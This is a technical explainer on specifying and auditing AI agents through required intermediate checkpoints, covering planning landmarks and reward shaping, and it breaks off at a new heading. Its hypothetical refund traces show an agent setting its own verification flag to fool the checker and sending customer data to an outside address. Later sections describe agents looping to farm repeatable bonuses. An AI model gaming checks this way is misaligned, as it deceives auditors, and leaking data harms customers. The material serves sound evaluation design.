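# Checkpoint states: specifying and auditing AI agents by the intermediate states they must reach

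## What a checkpoint state is

A checkpoint state is a condition on an AI agent's environment that must become true at some point in every acceptable run of a task. For example, a shop that lets an agent pay refunds might require that the customer be marked as verified in its records before any money moves, without specifying how the agent verifies them. Developers use these conditions to test and train agents and to audit what they did. Researchers who build benchmarks, which are shared test sets for comparing agents, usually call them milestones.

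### Agents, states and traces

An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by acting, looking at the result and acting again. An action is one thing the agent does, such as calling a software tool, clicking a button or sending a message. The state is everything about the agent's environment that a check could read at one moment, such as files, database records and settings. The trace, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of one run, with states, actions and messages in order. What an agent writes in the trace may not match the state. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a booking agent that ends its run by announcing a successful booking, although the run should be judged by whether the reservation exists in the database.

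Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing the next action from the current state. A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action, and training adjusts the policy to collect the most reward over time. Customer-service research also uses "policy" to mean a company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates support desks for a shop and an airline and gives the agent a policy document in this second sense. One of the shop's rules requires the agent to authenticate every customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID.

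What counts as "state" in practice depends on the verifier, the program or model that decides whether the agent has passed a checkpoint. In *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark that changes a web agent's instructions partway through the task, the verifier reads only the current browser page, so each milestone has to be recognisable from that page. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple for assistants that use phone tools, stores the databases and the dialogue at every turn, and its checkpoint conditions can refer to either. In *AgentEval* (2026), the checks on product returns read captured state. They cover the return status, the items and the refund method, but not whether the agent made the disclosures it owed or the customer gave informed confirmation.

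### The definition

Write a trace as s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂ and so on, where s₀ is the starting state and each action leads from one state to the next. A checkpoint is a function c that takes a state and returns 1 if the condition holds there and 0 if it does not. A checkpoint specification then has two parts:

- a finite set of checkpoints c₁, …, cₙ;
- an order graph, whose arrows run between checkpoints and never form a loop. An arrow from cᵢ to cⱼ means that the agent must pass cᵢ before cⱼ.

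For a given trace, let tᵢ be the first time at which cᵢ returns 1. If it never does, tᵢ is infinite. The trace satisfies the specification when every tᵢ is finite and tᵢ < tⱼ for every arrow from cᵢ to cⱼ.

If no chain of arrows connects two checkpoints, the agent may pass them in either order. A condition that already holds in the starting state has a first time of 0, so a customer who arrives logged in doesn't need to log in again. The strict inequality rules out a single action that makes both ends of an arrow true at once; a designer who wants to allow that can write ≤ instead. Because only first times count, a condition may lapse after it has held. If the customer's verified session must still be open when the refund goes through, the designer must write that into the refund checkpoint itself.

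*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition for tasks on desktop computers and phones. Each checkpoint is a node in a directed acyclic graph (one whose arrows never form a loop) and has a function that returns yes or no depending on the environment's state. For a file-editing task, the function tests whether the file on disk has the right contents, whether the agent used a command line or a graphical editor.

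Lu and colleagues work through an example with more structure. A user asks the assistant to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. the cellular setting changes to "on";
2. the assistant searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1;
3. the assistant calls the send-message tool with the right arguments, after 1 and 2;
4. the message database holds a message to the right number with roughly the right text, after 3.

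Milestones 2 and 3 fit the definition even though they are tool calls, which look more like actions than states. The system logs every tool call in the same record that holds the databases, so a check can read them. Many benchmarks mix tool calls and states. *DynSTEER* (2026) allows a node in its graphs to be a tool call, a change of state or a message.

Checkpoints only require things to happen, so to rule things out, a designer adds forbidden events, which must not occur even if the agent passes every checkpoint. Lu and colleagues call these events minefields, and a run in which one occurs scores zero. The graphs in *DynSTEER* also include minefields.

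### Two other meanings of "checkpoint"

Machine-learning engineers already use "checkpoint" for two other things. One is a file of a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, saved partway through training. The other is a snapshot of an agent's environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "checkpointing" to mean saving the whole environment to disk, including files, browser cookies and databases, so that an agent can resume from that step.

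A checkpoint state is a condition that a vast number of different states might meet. It can't be reloaded like a snapshot, which is one complete state. The two often appear together. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on training agents to operate a computer, describes a planning agent that splits an office task into three milestones with checks: update a record, prepare a report, and export a searchable PDF. Once an attempt has passed a milestone, the system keeps the saved state, which the report calls a checkpoint, and starts further attempts from there. In that vocabulary, the milestone is the condition and the checkpoint is the snapshot. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Benchmarking the Residual*. They define each stage of a long task by an acceptance condition rather than by a number of turns or tool calls, and use "checkpoint" for the declared starting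 point from which they run the agent on a single stage.

### Specifications as rules that sort traces

There are many ways to specify a task to an agent or its examiner. We can treat each specification as a rule that sorts all possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable, then compare specifications by finding the traces they sort differently.

The narrowest rule accepts a single sequence of actions. LangChain, which publishes tools for building agents, offers a "strict" evaluator that passes a run only if its messages and tool calls match those of a reference run in the same order. A final-state check, at the other extreme, ignores everything before the end. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of a conversation with the one database that a correct run should produce, and also check that the agent's replies contain the required information. *AstronOS* (2026) notes that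 agent benchmarks increasingly use final-state checks, and its examples include well-known tests of coding, web browsing and desktop work.

A checkpoint specification covers more than the last state but less than the full list of actions. Temporal logic formulas and reward machines (small automata that track which checkpoints the agent has passed) can express the same kind of rule, while process supervision grades every step. Some rules can be checked during the run. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keep a running list of tool calls, outputs and tool state, and test whether each proposed call would break a rule such as "authenticate before accessing data". An ordering violation can be detected as soon as it happens, but a missing checkpoint can be detected only when the run ends.

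Reward fits this picture less neatly because it gives each run a number, and someone still has to decide which numbers are good enough. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish a task from the language a designer uses to convey it to a learner. They say a task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of traces, and reward is one language for conveying it. They prove that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of their examples, there are two states with two actions in each, and every policy is acceptable except the one that picks the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally best also makes the unacceptable one equally best. A lower reward for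 the second action makes the unacceptable policy score below the others, but then the acceptable policies no longer score the same.

If all that matters is whether a trace satisfies the checkpoints, they can sort traces but not rank them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about temporal logic formulas. In a deterministic environment, a formula only divides deterministic policies into two groups, so it cannot put three of them in order. Paying a stranger and doing nothing are both classed as "unacceptable", although most shops would much prefer that the agent do nothing. Partial scores, which give credit for the share of checkpoints passed, restore some ranking.

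### A refund in five traces

Refunds are a favourite test case because the procedure is short and everyone understands why the order matters. Anthropic uses one to illustrate how to grade a support agent, pairing a check that the records show a processed refund with required calls to verify identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. Suppose, then, that a shop's refund agent has four checkpoints:

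1. **Identity verified:** the customer's record carries a "verified" flag.
2. **Eligibility confirmed:** the order's record shows that it qualifies for a refund.
3. **Refund recorded:** the payments database holds a refund of the right amount.
4. **Customer told:** the message log holds a notice of the refund to the customer.

The order graph has arrows from 1 to 3, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, the same shape as in the text-message example. Four events can happen one after another in 24 orders, and this graph allows two of them. The example continues with five runs.

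- **Trace A** is compliant. The agent verifies identity, confirms eligibility, pays the refund and tells the customer.
- **Trace B** is also compliant, with the first two steps swapped.
- **Trace C** pays the refund first. The agent then verifies identity, confirms eligibility and tells the customer.
- **Trace D** looks like A in the records, but the agent sets the "verified" flag itself without checking anyone.
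- **Trace E** follows A, except that between confirming eligibility and paying the refund the agent sends the customer's data to an outside address.

The table gives the step at which each checkpoint first becomes true, and the verdict of each kind of specification.

| Trace | First times of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Compliant in fact? | Final-state check | Exact match to A | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
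| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B | 2, 1, 3, 4 | Yes | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| C | 2, 3, 1, 4 | No | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| E | 1, 2, 4, 5 | No | Accept | Reject | Accept |

All five runs end with the same four entries in the shop's records, so a final-state check accepts all five. Trace C is what *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a corrupt success, a run that reaches the correct final state after breaking a required procedure. The software might not prevent this. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a support desk whose refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, reasoning that a real payments system would do the same. If the order is refundable at full price, skipping the check does not change the amount. Yao and colleagues concede that passing their own check may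 be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent might issue a return that the customer never confirmed. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 80.1% of the runs with a correct outcome failed their process checks.

Exact matching catches C, D and E, but it also rejects B, which did nothing wrong. That is a serious defect when agents vary their route from run to run. When Mohammadi added a required sequence of tools to a rule-based checker, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed. Some of those runs may have had faults that the original rules missed, so 27 is an upper limit on the false alarms. LangChain also has an "unordered" mode, which accepts the same tool calls in any order. It would accept B, but it would also accept C, because C consists of exactly the same calls as A.

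The checkpoints separate B from C because the refund in C has a first time of 1, earlier than the verification at 2. The comparison has to use first times to catch this. Under the rule that Xu and colleagues use, a checkpoint becomes active once the agent has passed its prerequisites, and the evaluator then tests whether the condition holds in the current state. In trace C the refund checkpoint would become active after the third step, the refund would still be on record, and the run would pass. Lu and colleagues look for the best-scoring match between milestones and turns that respects the graph. Trace C could also pass this test, because a refund that appears in one database snapshot normally appears in all the later ones. Neither benchmark was built to check refunds, and this leniency does little harm when the task is editing a file or sending a text. But a rule meant to stop money going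 to strangers should fail any run that issues the refund before verification, even if both conditions hold later.

Trace D is an example of gaming, because the agent made the verifier report a pass without bringing about what the checkpoint was meant to stand for. Trace E shows a coverage gap. Sending the data out matters a great deal, but no checkpoint or forbidden event describes it.

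## Choosing the checkpoints: states every solution needs and states a rule requires

Some conditions belong on a checkpoint list because no run can finish the task without meeting them. A phone can't send a text message while its cellular service is off, so an agent must make sure the service is on before sending one. Other conditions belong on the list because a rule requires them. A payments system may allow an agent to refund anyone, even if the shop requires the agent to verify the customer first. Researchers in automated planning developed the theory of unavoidable conditions, which they call landmarks, well before language-model agents existed. Their definitions also help clarify the purpose of the conditions that rules require.

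### Landmarks

A planning task consists of the available actions, a starting state and a goal. A planning program searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. In the usual notation, a state is a set of facts, and a plan must end in a state that contains every goal fact. Each action has three lists: preconditions, which must hold before the action; an add list of facts it makes true; and a delete list of facts it makes false.

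*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every plan. More exactly, L is a landmark if, for every plan a₁, …, aₙ, L holds after the first i actions for some i from 0 to n. Since i can be 0 or n, starting facts and goal facts are trivially landmarks. If a task has no plan, every fact is a landmark because no plan exists to serve as a counterexample, so the definition is useful only for tasks that can be solved.

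The running example has four blocks. D sits on C, and A, B and C are on the table. The goal is to have C on A and B on D, and a robot arm can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. The arm has to move C, so C must be clear at some point. "C is clear" is therefore a landmark, although it is neither a starting fact nor part of the goal.

Agents work in less predictable places, where a tool may time out or a customer may give an unexpected answer. In *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) extend the definition of a landmark to actions with chance outcomes. A condition is a landmark if it is true at some time in every history that reaches the goal, whatever policy produced that history. They prove that the older methods still work if one replaces each uncertain action with one certain action for each possible outcome, because any landmark of the simplified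 task is also a landmark of the original.

A landmark can also be a choice between facts, called a disjunctive landmark. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) gives the example of a box that must fly to another city when two planes are available. "The box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is a landmark, although neither fact is a landmark by itself. A checkpoint can take the same form.

The more ways there are to do a job, the fewer single facts they all require. Hoffmann and colleagues saw this in a test problem about exploring a planet. With one rover, their program found useful landmarks, such as the place where the rover must stand to take a sample. With several rovers that could each reach most places, it found hardly any. An agent with a browser, a command line and a dozen tools is much closer to the case with several rovers.

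### Orders between landmarks

Landmarks often have to come in a particular order. Richter and Westphal define three orders that every plan obeys:

- **Natural:** whenever L′ is true, L was true at some earlier time.
- **Necessary:** L is true immediately before any action that makes L′ true.
- **Greedy-necessary:** L is true immediately before L′ becomes true for the first time.

In the blocks example, the arm first clears C by lifting D off it, so D must be clear just before C is. The arm could later put A on C and lift it off again, which would not require D to be clear. The order is therefore greedy-necessary but not necessary. If two checkpoints have a natural order, every successful run reaches them in that order anyway.

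There is also a weaker relation, called a reasonable order, which a plan can break by taking extra steps. It is reasonable to achieve L before L′ if a plan that achieved L′ first would have to undo it to achieve L, then achieve L′ again. Putting B on D first meets one of the two goals, but D is still on top of C, so the arm has to take B off again. Similarly, it's reasonable to load a box onto a truck before driving to the airport, but the truck can drive there empty, come back for the box and still deliver it.

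Reasonable orders are good advice, but requiring them can rule out correct solutions. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, reasonable orders hold between nearly all pairs of goals, and forcing a planner to obey them would rule out every solution. Their program only suggests these orders to the planner. A checkpoint designer should be just as careful, because an arrow included only for efficiency will fail runs that are inefficient but correct.

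### Finding landmarks

Hoffmann and colleagues find candidates by working backwards from the goal, a method known as back-chaining:

1. Start with the goal facts as the first candidates.
2. For each candidate, collect the actions that could make it true.
3. Add any precondition that all of those actions share as a new candidate, ordered before the old one.
4. Repeat until no new candidates appear.

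If step 2 covers every action that could achieve the candidate, the results are certain to be landmarks, but many landmarks can be missed. For example, a package can reach an airport by local truck or by plane, and those two actions have little in common, even though the package must arrive by truck the first time. The program therefore uses only the earliest actions that could achieve each candidate, which finds more landmarks but also some false ones.

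One of their examples is a road map on which a traveller can go from A to D either through E or through B and C. The route through E is shorter, so the program selects "at E" as a candidate landmark. It then deletes every action that leads to E and tests whether D is still reachable. D can still be reached through B and C, so the program drops E.

To make this check fast, the program ignores delete lists, so facts stay true once they become true. This makes goals easier to reach, so if the goal is still unreachable, the fact is certainly a landmark. If the goal is reachable, the fact may still be a landmark in the real task, so the program misses some landmarks but keeps no false ones.

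Deciding exactly whether a fact is a landmark is much harder. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input and is at least as hard as any other problem that can. The difficulty comes from planning itself. A task with n facts can have 2ⁿ states, and deciding whether a plan exists is already PSPACE-complete. Hoffmann and colleagues show that deciding whether a task has no plan can be turned into a question about a landmark.

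A program that could always recognise landmarks could also tell whether any planning task has a solution. Suppose we add a new fact L and two new actions to a planning task. The first action is always available and makes L true. The second requires L and makes all the goal facts true at once. Taking these two actions in order always solves the enlarged task. If the original task had no plan, every plan for the enlarged task must use them, so L is a landmark. If the original task had a plan, that plan still works without making L true, so L is not a landmark.

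Another problem is that people who write checkpoints for software agents rarely have a full list of the actions an agent can take. A fact may be unavoidable with the tools the designer had in mind but easy to avoid for an agent that can write its own scripts.

### What landmarks are good for

Planners use landmarks to measure progress. LAMA, the planner Richter and Westphal describe, estimates how far a state is from the goal by counting the landmarks still to be achieved. It won its section of the 2008 International Planning Competition. Landmarks also divide a long search into short ones. Hoffmann and colleagues tested a planner called FF on 20 delivery tasks with 50 packages each. On its own, FF solved none within the time limit, but it solved all 20 with landmarks as intermediate goals. In other sizes of the delivery problem, where both versions solved some tasks, the plans found using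 landmarks were longer.

If each state offers b choices and the goal is d steps away, a simple search takes time proportional to bᵈ. Chan and colleagues calculate that, in the best case, k evenly spaced landmarks reduce this to k × b^(d/k). For three choices and twelve steps, four landmarks reduce the figure from 531,441 to 108. They also warn that a planner can reach one landmark in a way that puts a later one, or the goal itself, out of reach. For example, an agent might verify a customer and then lock the account. So a run that reaches a landmark has done something it needed to do, but it may no longer be able to reach the goal.

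If a checkpoint is a landmark, every run that reaches the goal passes through it, so requiring it in addition to the goal excludes no successful run. A checkpoint constrains how the agent reaches the goal only if some successful run could skip it.

In the refund example, the agent's goal is that the refund is on record and the customer has been told. Suppose first that the payments system rejects any refund for a customer without the "verified" flag. The flag is then a precondition of the only action that records a refund, so back-chaining would find it. Every run that pays a refund passes this checkpoint, so requiring it doesn't change the verdict on any successful run.

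Now suppose the system pays anyone, much like Mohammadi's refund tool. An agent can then reach the goal without verifying anybody, so "verified" is no longer a landmark. The checkpoint matters most here, because it rejects runs that a check on the goal alone would accept. It comes entirely from the shop's rule, so searching through the software's actions would not reveal it.

The same reasoning applies to arrows. If the shop also wants the flag set at the end, the flag becomes a goal fact and so a landmark by definition. Trace C, which pays first and verifies afterwards, meets that goal and violates only the arrow from verification to refund. The refund and the notice to the customer are both part of the goal, but an agent could announce a refund before making it, so the arrow between them is a rule too.

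Landmarks are still worth keeping on the list because they show how far a failed run got. They can also expose faults in the software. If a system is supposed to block refunds without the flag and one goes through, the block is broken. But the identity check isn't a landmark just because the flag is, since the payments system would accept the flag that the agent sets for itself in trace D.

### Testing a proposed checkpoint

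You can classify a checkpoint by looking for a successful run that avoids it. If no such run exists, every solution needs the checkpoint. If one exists but you wouldn't accept it, the checkpoint expresses a rule and should stay. If you would accept it, the checkpoint is wrong because it rejects a legitimate way of doing the task. The table shows this test applied to the refund agent, assuming that the shop's rules allow verification either by email or by name and zip code.

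| Proposed checkpoint | Can a run reach the goal without it? | Is such a run acceptable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on record | No, it is part of the goal | – | Landmark |
| Customer verified, where the system blocks unverified refunds | No | – | Landmark |
| Customer verified, where the system pays anyone | Yes | No | Rule; keep it |
| Customer verified by email | Yes, by using name and zip code | Yes | Too narrow; accept either method |

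A designer can search for such a run by comparing successful traces from several agents, or by switching off a tool and seeing whether an agent still finishes. One such run proves that the condition is not a landmark, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it is one, since a better agent might succeed without meeting the condition. The planner's check on the road map is stronger because it starts from a complete list of moves.

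The last row of the table is the same mistake as requiring every traveller to pass through E, and it is easy to make when the checkpoints come from one worked solution. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for debugging teams of agents. The tool edits a failed run at the suspected mistake, reruns the agents from there and measures whether they get further. For tasks with human-written solution steps, a language model turns those steps into up to five milestones, and progress is the change in the share of milestones achieved.

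Milestones that belong to only one route could make a correct diagnosis look false. Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as refuted if at least two of three reruns follow the edit, fewer than two succeed, and progress is no more than 20%. If the edit sends the agents down another workable route and they run out of time, they may miss the written solution's milestones even though the edit helped.

### Checkpoints written by language models

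Writing checkpoints by hand for thousands of tasks is slow, so researchers now generate them with language models. Three recent systems try different ways to keep the generated checkpoints from requiring one particular solution when others would also work.

*DynSTEER* generates a graph of milestones before the agent starts. The model sees the instruction, the catalogue of tools and some information about the starting state, but no reference solution and no hidden tests. The prompt tells it to include a node only if "every valid completion must reach that operation or goal", which is close to the definition of a landmark. The system then builds the graph in four steps:

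1. The model writes several candidate graphs, with six as the target, based on different ways of doing the task.
2. A program discards any candidate that names a tool that doesn't exist, contains a loop or uses a value before the step that produces it.
3. The program keeps the nodes and arrows that appear in a majority of the remaining candidates.
4. It removes redundant arrows, such as one from the first node to the third when the first must already precede the second and the second must precede the third.

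The vote is a rough search for a run that avoids the state. A node that belongs to only one route will usually lose. But a majority is a weaker standard than the definition, under which one valid plan without the state rules it out. With six candidates, a node needs four votes, so it can be kept even if the other two candidates are valid plans that omit it. Requiring all six votes would fix that, but one faulty candidate could then remove a real landmark.

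In *DynaRev*, the milestones decide when the simulated user changes the request. The benchmark defines a milestone as an "inevitable semantic stage" of the goal so far, meaning a stage that every successful run should reach whatever it clicks on along the way. The language model that writes milestones has to follow several rules:

- A milestone must follow from the instructions already given, without hinting at the next change.
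- It must describe a completed stage of the task, rather than a click or a state copied from a reference run.
- It must hold even if the results are empty. "The search has been limited to the requested criteria" is acceptable, while "a list of results is on display" is not, because a correct search might find nothing.
- Among the stages that qualify, the model should prefer an early one, since a milestone that restates the whole goal says nothing about progress.

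The last rule deals with a weakness of landmarks in general, which is that the definition admits plenty of useless ones.

These milestones fall at very different points in different runs. On a subset of tasks, the first one came on average 56.8% of the way through the agent's run on the initial instruction, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. Interrupting at a fixed percentage of each run would often have caught agents at different stages of the same task. Two people also inspected 30 of the moments at which the system judged a milestone reached. One found the timing right in 90.0% of cases and the other in 76.7%. This tested the verifier's timing, but not whether the milestones were inevitable. The paper acknowledges that meaningful stages may be harder to identify in tasks that can be completed in very different ways.

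Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, use a different safeguard. They compare agent runs with and without "skills", which are packages of instructions for a certain kind of work. A model writes the checklists from the task instruction and the benchmark's official tests, and it isn't given any runs or a reference solution. Building the checklists from the skill documents would have been risky, because a skill recommends one procedure and a good run might use another.

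Each checklist item must include a word-for-word quotation from the task instruction, and a program confirms that the quotation appears there. The model produced 713 items for 87 tasks, between 4 and 15 per task, and all passed these mechanical checks. Official tests already covered 82.3% of the items. Those items are in effect part of the goal, so they can be used to grade a failed run but can't exclude a run that passes all the tests. Any new constraint has to come from the remaining 17.7%, or about 126 items.

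Quotation stops a model from inventing requirements, but it can't stop the model from leaving some out, and the instruction itself may be incomplete. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example from a software-repair benchmark. Two attempts to fix the same fault satisfied all three requirements that the model had drawn from the problem description, but only one passed the official tests.

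### What the missing share means for an audit

*DynSTEER* gives the clearest figures on omissions, because experts had already written milestone graphs for the ToolSandbox tasks. Precision is the share of generated items that the experts also listed, recall is the share of the experts' items that the system generated, and F1 is their harmonic mean. For all tool operations counted together, precision was 84.0%, recall 81.9% and F1 82.9%. For forbidden events, precision was 91.8%, recall 75.3% and F1 82.7%.

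The two F1 scores are almost the same, but the system missed about 25% of the experts' forbidden events, compared with about 18% of their tool operations. The 509 scenarios in the experiment contain 704 forbidden events, so at that rate about 174 would be missing from the graph, and an agent could trigger any of them undetected. The experts also did not list 8.2% of the system's forbidden events. Because DynSTEER can stop a run as soon as it detects a forbidden event, some of these extra entries could end runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

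If a task needs five operations and the system has an independent 81.9% chance of finding each one, it finds all five only 37% of the time. Omissions probably cluster in the harder tasks, so more graphs would be complete than this calculation suggests, but the incomplete ones would be missing more operations. Either way, an auditor can't treat 82.9% as the chance that a particular graph is complete.

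Omitting a checkpoint that expresses a rule is more serious than omitting a landmark. If a landmark is missing, the auditor has less detail about failed runs, but every successful run would have passed that checkpoint anyway. An agent can break a rule without the audit reporting a violation if the graph lacks the rule's checkpoint. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of omission, so a graph could match the experts on nearly every landmark and still omit the one verification step the shop cares about.

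That risk is greatest when the rule is in a document the model never sees. The model can learn from a list of tools that a refund needs an order number. But if the refund tool allows refunds to unverified customers, the list won't show that the shop forbids them. A person who knows the shop's policy should therefore write the rule-based checkpoints and forbidden events, and measure how many of them the model finds on its own. The model can propose the landmarks, where an omission does less harm.

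## Training an agent to reach checkpoints

A trainer can use a list of checkpoints by giving the agent one checkpoint at a time as its goal, so that it learns to reach each one, or by having it work on the whole task and earn extra reward as it passes checkpoints. Recent work on language agents mostly takes the second approach. The extra rewards are easy to add to existing training methods, but an agent may learn that it earns more reward by collecting checkpoints than by finishing the task.

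### A goal as an input

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs and picks an action that should bring the goal closer. A single network can then pursue many goals. The value function also takes the goal as an input. It estimates Q(s, a, g), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues towards goal g. Training usually discounts later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

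*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal, like a checkpoint, as a function that returns 1 or 0 for any state. The agent receives −1 for every step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for a step that meets it, so a designer who can write the check also has the reward. But this reward is sparse. An agent that never reaches the goal gets −1 at every step, so it can't tell good actions from bad ones.

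In one puzzle, an agent must turn a random row of n bits into a random target row by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are already about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent will practically never reach the target.

### Learning from a failed run

Hindsight relabelling gets around this by treating a failed run as a successful attempt to reach the state where it ended. Suppose a row of four bits starts at 0000 and the goal is 1110. The agent makes four moves and ends at 0011.

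| Step | Action | New state | Reward if the goal is 1110 | Reward if the goal is 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Flip bit 4 | 1001 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Flip bit 1 | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Flip bit 3 | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

The training program then does the following:

1. It stores the four steps with the original goal and a reward of −1 each.
2. It stores a second copy of the same steps, with 0011 in place of the original goal, and recalculates the rewards.
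3. It updates the value function on a random sample of stored steps of both kinds.

From the last row, the network learns that flipping bit 3 is a good move in state 0001 when the goal is 0011. Through later updates, it learns that the move at step 3 was also good, because it brought the agent within one move of that goal. After many such runs with different endings, the network can learn the general rule of flipping bits that differ from the goal, which works for 1110 too.

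The swap is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. It requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose, and a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies.

In the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, a standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved the puzzle up to 50 bits. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift an object to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Rewards based on the object's distance from the target did worse than the sparse reward, and no version of them solved any task. In some of those runs the arm learned to leave the box alone, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced the arm's reward.

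Relabelling would also let a refund agent learn from a run that verifies the customer but then runs out of time, because that run reached the first checkpoint. But it would also treat a run that pays an unverified customer as a successful example of reaching "refund recorded". To prevent this, the designer would have to make prior verification part of the refund goal and include in the state whether it happened.

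### Chaining goals

An agent that can reach any single checkpoint can follow a whole order graph. A controller picks a checkpoint whose prerequisites the agent has passed, gives it to the policy as a goal, waits for the verifier to report a pass and then picks the next one. *HiPER*, a 2026 training method for language agents, similarly uses one level to plan subgoals and another to carry them out, and trains both together. Subgoals can help even without training. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that planning with subgoals during the run raised the success rate of Google's Gemini models on web tasks by about ten percentage points.

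A chain of stages is weakest where one stage hands over to the next, because many states satisfy a checkpoint and some are bad starting points for the next stage. Suppose a refund agent can verify customers in two ways. The first takes two steps but irritates customers so much that only half stay for the refund. The second takes four steps, and 95% stay. A policy that loses one point per step until the customer is verified will choose the first method, even though the second would complete almost twice as many refunds.

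One remedy is to write the missing condition into the checkpoint, such as "verified, and still in the conversation". This works if the designer can foresee what the next stage requires. The other is to base the reward on the next stage's value function. If the agent reaches the first checkpoint in state s′, the trainer rewards it with the estimated value of s′ for reaching the second checkpoint, so a quick arrival earns little reward if the agent is unlikely to reach the second checkpoint from there.

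### When intermediate rewards save work

Instead of switching goals, a trainer can keep the whole task as the goal and add a reward at each checkpoint. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, worked out how much computation this can save. They analyse value iteration, an algorithm that starts with a value of zero for every state and then sweeps through all the states again and again, applying the update

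V(s) ← max over actions of [r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state it leads to.

Each sweep spreads the value of a reward one step further. After the first sweep, only states one step from a reward have a positive value, and after the second, states two steps away do too. If only the goal gives a reward, the agent has no guidance at the starting state until the number of sweeps equals that state's distance from the goal. If every checkpoint also gives a reward, the number of sweeps only has to equal the longest distance between consecutive checkpoints, counting the start and the goal as checkpoints. In an example on a small grid, this reduces the number of sweeps from eight to three.

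The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every action has a single, certain outcome.
- The agent can enter each checkpoint at most once in a run.
- Every route to the goal passes through all the checkpoints in the same order.
- All the checkpoints pay the same positive reward.

The third assumption means, in effect, that the checkpoints are landmarks with natural orders between them. When all four assumptions hold, the agent still finds the shortest route to the goal. Checkpoints reduce the computation in value iteration much less than landmarks reduce it in a branching search, because value iteration never explores separate sequences of actions.

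Value iteration also needs a complete model of the environment, which an agent on the web doesn't have. Zhai and colleagues therefore ran experiments with agents that learn by trial and error, and found that intermediate rewards still helped. In a maze with a single path, all 100 agents trained with intermediate rewards reached the goal after 36 practice runs, compared with 10 of 100 trained without them.

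If different routes pass through different checkpoints, the saving usually remains, but the agent may not settle on the shortest route. The researchers tested this in a maze of locked doors, where agents got a reward of 2 for each key they collected and each door they opened. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. When the reward for reaching the goal was 10, the agents settled on a 24-step route with more doors. When it was 1,000, their final routes averaged 12.2 steps.

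The assumption that an agent can enter a checkpoint only once matters even more. In a version of Pac-Man, agents that earned a reward of 1 for each food pellet won 98.4% of games after 2,500 practice games. Agents that also earned 1 for every move they survived won 12.9%. A pellet disappears once eaten, but an agent can collect the survival reward for as long as it dodges the ghost.

### How a bonus changes the best policy

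A little arithmetic shows how a repeatable checkpoint bonus can make finishing the task a mistake. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the agent is about to enter a checkpoint that pays 1. The goal is three steps further on and pays 5. If the agent enters the checkpoint and goes on to the goal, it earns

1 + 0.9³ × 5 = 4.65.

If it steps out of the checkpoint and back in every two steps for ever, it earns

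1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

An agent that learns better is more likely to choose the loop. A refund agent could loop in the same way by logging a customer out and verifying them again. In this layout, the goal must be worth more than 1 / (γ(1 − γ²)) for the agent to choose it over the loop. That threshold is 5.85 when γ is 0.9 and 50.8 when γ is 0.99. Agents that value the future more need a more valuable goal because they put more weight on later trips round the loop.

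Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The program drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger for a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, since touching it repeatedly can earn more reward than scoring.

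### A bonus that cancels out

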